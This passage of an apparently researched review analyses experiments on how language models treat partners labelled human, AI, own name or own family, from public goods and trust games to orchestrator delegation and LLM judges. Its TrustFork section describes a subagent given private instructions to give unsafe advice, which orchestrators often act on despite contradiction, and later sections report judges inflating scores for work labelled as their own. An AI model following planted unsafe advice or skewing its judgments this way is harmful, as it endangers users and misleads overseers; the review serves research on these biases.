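However, a player only needs to believe that AIs reason further than humans to guess lower against them, which doesn't require a model of itself. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students also guessed lower against chatbots, and their guesses reflect what they thought of chatbots, not whether they were self-aware. Kim's introduction also distinguishes a "general stereotype" that AIs are more rational from a model's reasoning about its own decisions. But Kim counted a model as self-aware only if it guessed lower against AIs than against humans, so the finding that all 21 self-aware models did so follows from how they were selected.

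The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is more relevant, but the difference was small. Only eight of the 21 models had a lower median guess when the opponents were "like you", although 20 had a lower mean guess. The average difference between medians was 1.15 points. Kim's definition excluded models whose guesses clearly rose, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose median went from 3 to 15.

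A simple belief about ability could explain even this difference. "Other AI models" might include old and weak ones, while "AI models like you" suggests opponents good enough to be asked the same question. A model might reasonably expect lower guesses from the second group.

If a model reasoned that its opponents were copies of itself, it would have no particular reason to guess 0. Copies that reason identically choose the same number, so they tie whether it is 0 or 40. Researchers need a game in which playing against a copy changes the best choice.

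### Public goods and the model's own name

A public goods game meets this requirement. Each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, so a player can benefit from others' contributions while keeping their own points.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a version with two players and 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points per round and earned:

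(10 − *C*) + (1.6 × *T*)/2

Here *C* is the player's own contribution and *T* is the total from both players. Each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses a net 0.2. Each player earns 16 points in the round if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor earns 8 and the other 18.

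Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. The second statement was false in these games because each model played the other one in its pair. They also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task), telling each model to prioritise the common good, telling it to prioritise its own points, or giving it only the rules.

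Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without asking for the model's reasoning before each contribution or reminding it every round whom it was playing. The table gives the change in average contribution when the opponent had the model's own name, in games where both players had the same kind of instructions.

| Model | Common good: first version | Common good: reworded | Rules only: first version | Rules only: reworded | Own points: first version | Own points: reworded |
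|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first version, models contributed less to a namesake when both players were supposed to serve the common good, and more when both were supposed to serve themselves. When the models were given only the rules, the name made little difference. Most effects shrank after the rewording, and the average size of the difference across the nine combinations of instructions and four models fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. Because Long and Teplica changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasoning together, we can't tell which change mattered most.

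These differences also include the effects of the opponent's reactions. If GPT-4o contributes less in the first round, Claude Sonnet 4 may contribute less in the second, which may lead GPT-4o to cut its contribution again. The first round avoids this problem because neither model has seen the other play. In the first version, every model except Llama 4 showed a gap of two to three points in that round.

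In a third experiment, each model played with three real copies of itself, all given the same instructions. When told to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 contributed more to namesakes, by up to about 2.5 and 1.5 points respectively. Qwen3 also did so in the first five rounds. The models had done the reverse in the first version of the two-player game.

### Reciprocity, copies and taste

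A model might contribute more to its namesake for three reasons. It might expect the namesake to repay generosity in later rounds. It might reason that a copy of itself will make whatever choice it makes. Or it might put more weight on the namesake's points, which would be taste-based discrimination.

Contributing is worthwhile if the contributor expects the counterpart to match enough of the contribution. The contributor loses 0.2 points now for each extra point contributed. If the counterpart responds by contributing *m* more points in the next round, the contributor gets back 0.8*m*, and so gains overall when *m* is above 0.25.

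Reasoning about copies can justify a contribution even in a single round. Suppose a selfish model predicts with certainty that its opponent will choose the same number. If both contribute *C*, each earns 10 + 0.6*C*, so the best choice is to contribute 10. The argument also works without certainty. If the model predicts that the opponent's contribution will be *r* points higher for every point the model adds to its own, an extra point is worth −0.2 + 0.8*r*, which is positive when *r* is above 0.25.

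Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to contribute. Some judge an action by what it causes. They think a selfish model should keep its points, because the two models choose separately and neither choice causes the other. Others judge an action by what a player should expect on learning that they have taken it. A player who learns that they have contributed 10 should expect their copy to have done the same.

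A taste for its namesake has the same effect. If a model values each of its namesake's points at a fraction *a* of one of its own, contributing one more point is worth −0.2 + 0.8*a* to it, which is positive when *a* is above 0.25. A researcher who sees a model contribute everything to its namesake therefore can't tell which reason it had. To find out, the researcher has to remove some of the possible reasons and see whether the model's choice changes.

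| Reason for contributing | Still applies in the last round? | Still applies in the last round if the counterpart's contribution is already known? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reciprocity | No | No |
| Reasoning about copies | Yes | No |
| Taste | Yes | Yes |

Long and Teplica did not run the test in the last column, but their data include last rounds. In the first version, Llama 4's contributions often fell sharply towards the end of the game, and Qwen3 also cut back in the last round. After the rewording, Llama 4 still always stopped cooperating in the last round, but Qwen3 did not. Llama 4's earlier contributions apparently depended mainly on the prospect of getting something back.

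Reasoning about copies could explain why models told to be selfish gave more to namesakes in the first version of the experiment. It could also explain why the effect nearly vanished or reversed once the models no longer had to write out their reasoning, since they might not make such an inference without doing so. But in the third experiment, where the opponents really were copies, only Qwen3 gave significantly more to its namesakes when told to be selfish. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o showed no clear difference, and Llama 4 gave less.

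That game was a harder test because it had four players. If the multiplier was still 1.6, each contributed point returned only 0.4 to the contributor, so the contributor would gain from adding a point only if each copy's contribution also rose by more than half a point.

Reasoning about copies can't explain why models contributed less with namesakes when both players were instructed to serve the common good. Each contributed point adds 0.6 to the two players' combined total whatever the other player does, so a model following that instruction should contribute everything with any partner. Long and Teplica suggest that such models may have been wary of defection, which would be a belief about the namesake. Even then, holding back makes sense only as a way to discipline the namesake in later rounds.

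A fixed taste for namesakes also would not change direction with the instructions. To explain the change by taste, we would have to suppose that selfish instructions gave models one taste and instructions to serve the common good gave them the opposite one. In their stated reasoning, models rarely mentioned playing against themselves, but they occasionally noted that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities, which suggests a belief about the opponent.

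Comparing "GPT-4o" with "another AI agent" also doesn't separate the effect of GPT-4o's own name from the effect of any specific name. GPT-4o might have changed its contributions as much if Long and Teplica had told it, truthfully, that it was playing Claude Sonnet 4. The self-label works only if a model recognises its own name, and in a few games Claude Sonnet 4 treated "Claude Sonnet 4" as some other AI.

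### Trust games with human and AI partners

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a human label, which Long and Teplica did not. In its trust game, each model had $10 and decided how much to send to its partner. The results describe an early generation of models, namely GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna.

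Most of the models Xie and colleagues tested sent more money to a human than to another language-model agent. Compared with what it sent to an unlabelled partner, the largest Vicuna model sent $0.40 more to a partner labelled as human and $0.84 less to one labelled as an agent, so about two-thirds of the $1.24 gap between the two labels came from sending less to agents. Without the unlabelled partner for comparison, the whole gap might have looked like generosity towards humans.

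In a trust game, a model may send more to humans than to agents because it expects humans to return more, or because it prefers humans to have the money. Fershtman and Gneezy separated these explanations by adding a dictator game, in which the partner cannot return anything. Xie and colleagues also ran a dictator game, but they report the effect of the human and agent labels only for the trust game.

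Their unlabelled results show why the dictator game is needed. People in an earlier study sent an average of $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, so much of what they sent in the trust game depended on the chance of a return. GPT-4 sent $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game, where it could get nothing back. If it sends more to one labelled group than another in the trust game, the reason could easily be that it is more generous to that group, even if it expects the same return from both.

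A non-exhaustive search for dictator, trust, ultimatum and bargaining experiments found no study in which the same models play both a trust game and a dictator game with partners labelled as human and as AI. Such a study would be cheap to run, and researchers could interpret its results the same way as Fershtman and Gneezy's.

An ultimatum game would test another belief, namely which offers the partner will accept. A model might offer an AI very little because it expects an AI to accept any positive amount, but offer a human half because people often reject unfair splits.

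In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the models made decisions as human characters, using 53 personas written by GPT-4, each with a name, age, job and background. A preference for human partners may therefore be the model's guess at what, say, a middle-aged teacher would do. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which tests newer models in dictator games, objects that playing such personas may not resemble how humans and AI usually interact.

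### Dividing points between two groups

In an allocation task, an agent divides points between two others and keeps none. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. They created 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In one condition, they randomly assigned the agents to two groups. In the other, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

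Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. Option 7 was the even split, and lower numbers favoured the recipient from the agent's own group. In one set of options, option 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while option 4 gave 15 to the recipient from the agent's own group and 9 to the other. Wang and colleagues varied how much the other group lost for each point that the agent's own group gained. The table shows the average option chosen.

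| Other group's loss per point gained | Both recipients in own group | One from each group, other group AI | One from each group, other group human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About one point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents favoured their own group over other agents, especially when the other group lost least by it. With humans, they stayed close to an even split, but they favoured their own group again when they doubted that the other group was human.

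The recipients had no work to do, so the agents were not predicting competence. Recipients also could not repay an agent directly, because they did not know who had allocated the points. But the instructions told each agent that its result would depend on what others allocated to it. This again allows a form of reasoning about copies, because all the agents ran on the same model and each might take its own choice as a sign of what the rest would do.

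If every agent favours its own group, each one gains when it is the favoured recipient and loses when it is the other one. When the other group loses about half a point for each point gained, everyone ends up better off on average. Option 1 gives one recipient 19 points and takes 14 from the other, an average of +2.5 each, while option 7 takes 2 points from both. When the other group loses about two points for each point gained, everyone ends up worse off, with an average of −4.5 under option 1 and 0 under option 7. The agents favoured their own group less in the second case, but they still favoured it, so mutual benefit can't explain all of their favouritism. The rest looks more like a taste for a meaningless group label.

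Agents split the points evenly when the other group was human, even though the same self-interest should have made them less fair to humans. No agent belonged to the human group, so agents as a whole could only gain by favouring their own.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of treating humans well, which models learn in training and apply when they believe that a human is involved. A rule of splitting points evenly with humans explains the results more simply than the alternative that the agents had two tastes, one for their own group and one for humans, which cancelled out. Favouritism towards the agent's own group was worth about 2.1, 2.7 and 3.9 options in the three sets, so a taste for humans would have had to match it by coincidence each time.

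The experiment can't distinguish a taste for humans from a rule of equal treatment because every human belonged to the other group. A better design would put humans and AIs in both groups. An agent choosing between a human and an AI, both from its own group, would then favour the human if it had a taste for humans, but a rule of equal treatment would still lead to an even split.

The "AI" labels in the all-agent condition were also somewhat unclear, because each agent played a student at the same school, with a name, hobbies and personality, and its instructions called the recipients students too. The results may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o mini portrays schoolchildren treating rival groups.

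### People dividing points with an AI

A similar experiment on people found almost no effect of the AI label. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, had 500 Americans estimate whether a cloud of dots contained more or fewer dots than a given number. The participants then decided how many points another agent should receive if it had made the same estimate, and how many if it had not. About half believed the agent was human, and the rest believed it was an AI.

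Participants gave more to an agent that agreed with them. Zhuang and colleagues measured this favouritism on a scale from −12 to 12, where 0 means that agreement made no difference. They had expected people to punish disagreement more harshly in an AI, since many people distrust algorithms, but the human and AI conditions differed by only 0.047 (95% interval −0.52 to 0.61). Participants' trust in AI was also unrelated to how they divided the points.

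The scores measure only how much agreement mattered, not whether people would give an AI as much as a human. Someone who gave AIs much less overall could still favour agreement equally in humans and AIs. No participant had to choose between a human and an AI, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents had to divide points between a human and a member of their own group. The two experiments therefore don't show that people and models differ in how they treat humans and AIs.

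### Who can use the money

In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, points stood for money, but the instructions did not make clear what an AI would do with it. Thirty-two of the 500 participants questioned this or suspected that the other agent did not exist. Excluding them did not significantly change the results, but their doubts point to a general problem with allocation tasks.

A human can buy food with ten dollars, but it's unclear what an AI agent would do with the money. An agent that wants to allocate money where it does the most good therefore has a reason to use the labels to predict who will benefit, and to favour the recipient labelled "human", even though neither recipient has any work to do.

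Suppose an agent must divide 20 points between a human and an AI, and believes that each point is worth 1 to the human and 0.2 to the AI. Giving everything to the human produces 20 units of benefit, while an even split produces 12. If the agent's task is to produce as much benefit as possible, favouring the human is statistical discrimination. The belief behind it could be inaccurate, for instance if the AI would spend its points on a service for a person in greater need. But if the experimenter counts only the points handed out, the same choice looks like taste-based discrimination.

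An agent may also infer from the label who can be harmed. In two of Wang and colleagues' three sets of options, favouring one recipient could take up to 21 points from the other. Taking something from a person is a familiar harm, but few people have firm views on whether an AI can lose anything that matters to it. An agent might therefore refuse to penalise humans without judging which recipient would benefit more from a gain. Such a refusal could explain an even split with humans better than a general wish to help them, which would have led the agents to give humans more than half.

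The trust game has the same problem. The models in Xie and colleagues' experiment may have sent less money to other agents than to humans because an agent seemed to have no use for it. Adding a dictator game would show whether expected returns caused the gap, but it wouldn't distinguish a taste for humans from a belief that humans benefit more from the money.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest looking for a resource that is equally useful to humans and AIs, since an AI might get more out of computing power than out of money. That would be difficult, because the agent would also have to believe the resource was equally useful. A simpler solution is to separate the recipient from the benefit. A researcher could tell the agent that every point given to either recipient sends one dollar to the same children's hospital, and that neither recipient gains or loses anything. The "human" label would then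 carry no information about who benefits, and an agent that still gave more points to the human would have either a taste for the label or a rule about how to treat people.

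## Experiments with model names, tiers and self-labels

A model's name is more specific than "human" or "AI" and often predicts how well the model will do the work. So does its tier, or place in the developer's range, such as "frontier" for the most capable models and "efficient" for cheaper, faster ones. An orchestrator that prefers a frontier model before seeing any of its work will probably be right more often than not. Some label gap is therefore rational, and a researcher testing for taste-based discrimination has to check whether the gap exceeds what the difference in competence justifies.

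### Priors that go out of date

The difference in competence changes whenever a developer releases a new model. A language model's training data ends before its release, so the data usually contains little about models that came out at the same time or later. An orchestrator may judge these models by what it knows about earlier ones with similar names.

People also infer a model's ability from its lineage. *DecisionBench* includes a profile of Claude Opus 4.7 that a curator compiled from public sources. Nobody had yet published the model's score on the current version of one test of tool use, so the curator inferred its ability from an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored roughly 70%. The curator marked this as a guess from lineage, but an orchestrator that makes the same guess from its training data may leave no record of it.

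Tiers are even less reliable, because they compare a model with the other models available at the time. *DecisionBench* sorts its models into three rough tiers. Kimi K2.6 is in the lowest and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the middle, but each solved about 32% of the tasks in GAIA, a test of general research questions that require tools. An orchestrator that relied on tiers would have wrongly expected Sonnet to do better at these tasks.

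An outdated prior does the most damage when the agent holds it firmly. Suppose an orchestrator learned that a small model fixes 60% of bugs, with a prior worth 200 observed tasks, and correctly believes that a large model fixes 80%. A new version of the small model fixes 85%. After *n* tasks at that rate, the orchestrator's estimate is:

(120 + 0.85*n*)/(200 + *n*)

This passes 80% only after 800 tasks. With a prior worth ten tasks, it would pass 80% after 40. A researcher who supplied a record of 200 tasks would see the orchestrator with the firmer prior still choose the worse model, and might conclude that it had a taste for large models.

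The orchestrator was wrong to apply its prior at full strength to a new version of the small model, though a firm prior would have been right if the model had not changed. An agent that knows its information is old should weaken its priors about models so that recent results count for more.

### Delegating to eleven named models

*DecisionBench* shows how orchestrators choose when they know their counterparts' names. Each of eleven models from seven companies takes a turn as orchestrator, with the other ten available as peers. The 23,375 task runs use tasks from GAIA and two other tests, one of simulated customer service and one of tool use.

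In the blind condition, the orchestrator sees only its peers' names. In three other conditions, its prompt also describes every peer, and it can open a fuller profile of any of them. The profiles come from public claims about each model in one condition, pass rates measured on a separate set of tasks in another, and summaries by two other language models in the third. In a fifth condition, the prompt contains no descriptions, but the orchestrator can look up the profiles with measured pass rates.

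The table shows how often orchestrators delegated to the best peer, the one with the highest measured pass rate on the skill the work seemed to require. The counts in the third column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Information about peers | Delegations scored | Sent to best peer | Share | Average GAIA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 48 | 14.2% | 40.7% |
| Public claims, in prompt | 227 | 17 | 7.5% | 39.5% |
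| Measured pass rates, in prompt | 250 | 52 | 20.8% | 40.3% |
| Written summaries, in prompt | 233 | 36 | 15.5% | 39.3% |
| Measured pass rates, on request | 122 | 36 | 29.5% | 40.8% |

Orchestrators that saw only names picked the best of their ten peers little more often than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Their priors about the names apparently predicted poorly which peer was best at a particular skill, although the orchestrators may also have been choosing on price or speed.

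When orchestrators looked up pass rates, the share of delegations that went to the best peer doubled, but the number of such delegations fell from 48 to 36. The share rose because delegations to other peers fell much more, from 291 to 86. The profiles may not have caused these changes, because the prompts in the conditions with profiles also included the guidance described earlier on when to delegate, which the blind condition lacked.

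Comparing the two conditions with measured pass rates avoids this problem, because they differ only in whether the prompt contains the descriptions. Orchestrators chose the best peer about nine percentage points more often without the descriptions. The standard error of that difference is about five points even if we treat every delegation as independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

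If the descriptions did mislead orchestrators, their format may be one reason. The profile of Claude Opus 4.7 lists handling long inputs as a weakness because the model passed only 12 of 22 such tasks, but it ranked second among the eight models measured on that skill. An orchestrator that avoided Opus for that reason would usually have chosen a worse peer.

In a regression across all three tests, each type of profile changed the average score by at most one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant. One reason is that orchestrators rarely delegated. In the customer-service test, they did so only 89 times in 7,260 task runs. Better choices about when and to whom to delegate could have made a large difference. *DecisionBench* estimates that handing each whole GAIA task to the best peer would have raised the average score from 41% to 68%.

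Delegation scoring is also rough. About 83% of delegations made with profiles fell under a single broad skill, the default category for using a tool. Some pass rates come from very few tasks, such as 11 for Claude Opus 4.7's compliance with company policy. The ranking of peers uses the same pass rates as the measured profiles, so an orchestrator that relied on public claims could choose sensibly and still appear to have chosen badly.

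### Models from the same company

Several orchestrators delegated to their own company's models more often than chance. GPT-5.5 did so the most, sending 36.5% of its 52 delegations to GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model available. Random choice would have sent about 10%.

Differences in competence could explain how Google's two models chose each other. Gemini 3 Flash chose Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1.5 times as often as chance, while Pro chose Flash 0.7 times as often as chance. In the blind condition, Pro solved 93% of GAIA tasks and Flash solved 41%. A taste for Google's models would have led Pro to favour Flash too.

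GPT-5.5's preference is harder to explain by competence, because *DecisionBench* places GPT-5.4 in a lower tier. GPT-5.4 was cheaper, at about a quarter of the cost per call across the whole study. GPT-5.5 may also have had more information about its predecessor than about other companies' models and chosen it for that reason. Either reason would make this statistical discrimination, but a taste for OpenAI models would fit the data equally well.

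*DecisionBench* can't separate the effect of a model's name from the effect of its competence, because every name is accurate. An orchestrator that chooses "Gemini 3.1 Pro" always gets Gemini 3.1 Pro, and any measured profile it reads describes that model's own results. A researcher could separate the two effects by showing the same profiles under neutral letters, as the call-centre study did when it left out the words "human" and "AI". If restoring the names changed the orchestrator's choices, the names would be influencing those choices beyond the effect of the pass rates.

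Swapping profiles between model names would be a stronger manipulation, but the results would be harder to interpret. If an orchestrator read that Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed most of its tasks, it might reasonably doubt the profile. If it still chose that model, it could be relying on a well-founded prior rather than showing a taste.

### Names in deployed systems

Records from deployed systems have a similar limitation, because names in ordinary use are usually true. A routing log records which model an orchestrator chose for each request, and may include the price and the result. It can show that orchestrators favour one name, but a researcher would also need to know which models they could choose from and what each was expected to cost. The log also has no results for the models the orchestrator passed over, so it can't reveal a learning trap.

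Changes to names and models could still be informative. If a developer improves a model without renaming it, orchestrators that keep avoiding it despite good recent results may have an outdated prior, be neglecting the evidence or have a taste against the name. If a company offers an unchanged model under a second name, a sudden shift in orchestrators' choices would be a label effect, provided that the price and description had not changed too.

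In a marketplace where agents buy services from one another, an agent can also use a counterpart's name to predict how it will bargain. A buyer might offer less to a seller labelled "small model" because it expects that seller to give in sooner. Random price limits, which List used with his card dealers, would help less here, because a buyer could know that the limits were random and still expect a small model to negotiate badly. If the seller could only accept or reject offers by a fixed rule that the buyer knew, the buyer would no longer have that reason to offer less.

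### Displayed identities and risky advice

Mao and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model names from those of the models themselves by changing what orchestrators see. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator assigns work to four subagents and decides whose advice to follow. One subagent has private instructions that make its advice unsafe, while the other three try to serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must choose a subagent to make each change.

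The eight orchestrators are a frontier and an efficient model from each of four families: GPT-5.6, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax. Mao and colleagues ran each model in up to three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents. They tested 16 combinations of model and harness, with 27,826 valid runs in total. In some tasks, the list of subagents hid their identities. In others, it gave each subagent's model name, tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's family. These labels were sometimes true and sometimes swapped or reversed.

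When another subagent contradicted the unsafe advice, orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates from 48% to 100% across the 16 combinations. This average does not isolate the effect of a trusted label, because it includes runs in which the list hid every identity. It covers all reasons for following the unsafe advice, including evidence neglect.

The average also weights each combination equally, however many contradictions its orchestrator received. In the most widely tested harness, 73% of tasks produced no evidence against any subagent's advice when orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, and 49% produced none even when orchestrators had to consult all four.

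Acting on unsafe advice did not always cause harm. Kimi K2.6 acted on the contradicted advice 100% of the time in that harness, yet had one of the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task.

### What changing the labels did

Reversing the true family labels raised the share of tasks in which the unsafe subagent received some of the work from 62.3% to 77.7%, and the share in which the orchestrator adopted its advice from 55.4% to 70.4%. Exchanging model names had almost the same effect, raising the first share from 64.2% to 79.1% and the second from 56.2% to 70.8%.

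Mao and colleagues emphasise a larger change. Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the unsafe subagent's response from 25.9% to 74.6%. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the other results, because an orchestrator can't adopt advice in 55.4% of tasks if it obtains it in only 25.9%. The percentages presumably refer to different sets of tasks, so the claim that reversing the labels nearly tripled the unsafe subagent's influence should be treated with caution.

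The comparisons also change more than the labels. In the examples that Mao and colleagues print, the tasks with true and altered labels use different sets of models as subagents. In one example, the two exchanged names belong to subagents that were giving honest advice. The unsafe subagent is listed as D with true labels and as A with exchanged labels. An orchestrator that tended to start at the top of the list would therefore give the unsafe subagent more work in the second version, whatever the names were.

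Reversing the tier labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator called the unsafe subagent first from 12.3% to 33.9%. But in every set of subagents that Mao and colleagues describe, all four belong to the same tier. They therefore share the same label, whether true or reversed, and it gives the orchestrator no reason to call one before another. Some other difference between the tasks, such as the unsafe subagent's place on the list, probably explains most of the rise.

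Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assessed most of what happened in each run, and it could see the same labels as the orchestrator. It judged that evidence supported the unsafe advice in 54.8% of tasks with true model names and 67.1% with exchanged ones. The labels may have influenced the judge as well as the orchestrator. In a sample of 96 runs, human experts agreed with the judge 92.7% of the time about whether the orchestrator had acted on contradicted advice. This suggests the judge was generally accurate, but it doesn't show that its errors were the same under every label.

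Even a clean label effect in these tasks would not have to reflect taste-based discrimination. An orchestrator might favour its own model family because it expects those models to be more capable or easier to work with. That belief could be correct, but the danger in these tasks came from one subagent's private instructions, not from the model it ran on, so even an accurate model name would not help the orchestrator detect it. The name should matter much less once another subagent has pointed out a specific problem.

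### Hiding names and verifying them

Mao and colleagues tested two ways of handling labels, using MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. One replaced all names with neutral letters and removed any mention of the names from the subagents' answers. The other kept the names and gave the orchestrator proof that they were genuine. The table shows two of the eight measures, scored from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

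| Harness | Missed risk: usual labels | Hidden | Verified | Final harm: usual labels | Hidden | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 24.9 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| OpenClaw | 25.7 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Pi | 23.1 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

Hiding the names improved 20 of the 24 scores across the three harnesses. The orchestrator noticed risks more often in all three harnesses, but final harm rose slightly in two. The score for giving subagents authority that the evidence did not support fell by at most 0.4 points, although we would most expect names to affect this measure. The comparison may understate the benefit of hiding names because the usual condition already included some tasks with hidden identities.

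Verifying the names increased final harm in every harness, though by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues suggest that proof of identity made the label more credible without making the advice safer, so a company that verifies its agents' identities still needs to check their work.

Hiding names, unlike a "ban the box" law, still lets the orchestrator see each agent's work, so it should help most when the orchestrator can compare several answers before choosing.

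### Work that the judge can see

A label adds less information when an agent judges finished work than when it delegates, because a judge can examine the work but a delegating agent has to predict it. Developers and researchers often use language models as judges to score other models' answers. A common worry is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work.

The way a text is written can influence a model's choice even without a label. Laurito and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between products with unlabelled descriptions, and it preferred GPT-4's description to the human one in about 88% of valid comparisons. Human research assistants preferred GPT-4's description in 28%, which suggests that it was not simply better. For scientific papers, GPT-4 chose the one with GPT-4's abstract 77% of the time, but the human assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, at 60%, so quality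 may explain much of that result. The experiment does not measure a label effect because the models saw no labels.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided differences in style by using a task that involved no writing. Ten language models each chose 20 elements for a story from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, so the wording of each element was the same whichever model chose it. Each model did this 30 times, giving 300 selections. A simple statistical classifier could still identify which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, which shows that the models had recognisable habits.

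The same ten models then rated every selection, without labels, from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Some gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, and some gave them lower scores. An unbiased judge could do either if its selections really were better or worse, so Chae and colleagues adjusted for how highly the judges as a whole rated each model's selections and for how strict each judge was.

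With all ten judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections. On each quality, at least 81% of their scores were one of two adjacent numbers. Without them, self-preference fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. A second analysis kept all ten judges and allowed each its own degree of self-preference. It also found no significant average effect, but large differences between judges. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark theirs down, so that the effects cancel out in the average.

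### The same selection under two labels

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections whose average scores from the same judge differed by no more than 0.25 points. The judge then scored each selection again under both the label "your own selection" and the label "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, by 0.43 points on average. The label raised scores equally for true and false claims, and scores did not depend significantly on who had actually made the selection.

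The table compares this label gap with how each judge scored its own selections in the first experiment, before adjustment for quality. The middle columns show how much each label changed the judge's scores from the scores it gave earlier without labels.

| Judge | Own minus others, unlabelled | Change under "own" label | Change under "other" label | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
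| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

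Six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second. The gap in scores between the two labels is more certain than its division into a bonus and a penalty, because the gap comes from comparing the same selection under both labels in the same experiment. Dividing it also requires the earlier scores, which came from a prompt that didn't mention authorship.

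### How close this comes to a test for taste

This design removes many of the reasons an unbiased judge might have to treat the labels differently. The selection is identical under both labels, the judge can read all of it, and nobody has to do any further work. The matching removes another reason, because selections that really were the judge's own had scored no better than the others. If a judge could measure quality perfectly, a label would add no information, and any gap between labels would reflect taste.

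But judging a story outline is subjective, and an uncertain judge has a reason to use the label as a clue. In Phelps's formula, if the judge gives its own reading of the selection a weight *w*, the label gap is (1 − *w*) times the difference it expects between its own selections and other models'. A gap of 0.43 therefore requires an expected difference of 0.86 points if *w* is 0.5, and 2.15 points, more than a third of the scale's range, if *w* is 0.8.

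The unlabelled scores don't justify expectations this high. Without labels, the ten judges scored their own selections an average of only 0.18 points above the others, before any adjustment. Qwen3.6-35B scored its own selections 0.90 points below the others when it saw no labels, yet it had the largest label gap in favour of "own". If it was using the label to predict quality, it predicted wrongly, and this would be inaccurate statistical discrimination.

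A judge could form such a belief in at least two ways. The words "your own selection" imply that the judge has already looked through the list and chosen these 20 elements as the most useful, which it might take as evidence that the selection is good by its own standards. The words "another language model" could suggest an older or weaker model than the nine that took part, as "other AI models" may have done in Kim's guessing game.

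Naming a specific model makes a label less vague, but it brings in that model's reputation. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial models judged blog posts labelled with real model names. The label "Claude" raised scores from all the judges, while "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. A taste for its own name can't explain why Gemini gave lower scores to posts labelled "Gemini". It may have learned from its training data that people rated other models more highly, and that opinion may have been out of date.

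Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with 90 research proposals written by the ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, first rewrote all the proposals in a similar style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with the "other" label. As a share of the scale's range, this is about a third of the effect on story selections.

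Proposals labelled as the judge's own scored 0.24 points higher for novelty but 0.12 points lower for feasibility. A judge with a general taste for its own work should have scored them higher on both. The judges may instead have expected their own ideas to be more original and harder to carry out. Or the label may have raised only their opinion of a proposal's novelty, and they then marked it down for feasibility because they associate new ideas with practical difficulties. In that case, a taste for their own work could still be the original cause.

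## Measuring beliefs and ruling out other explanations

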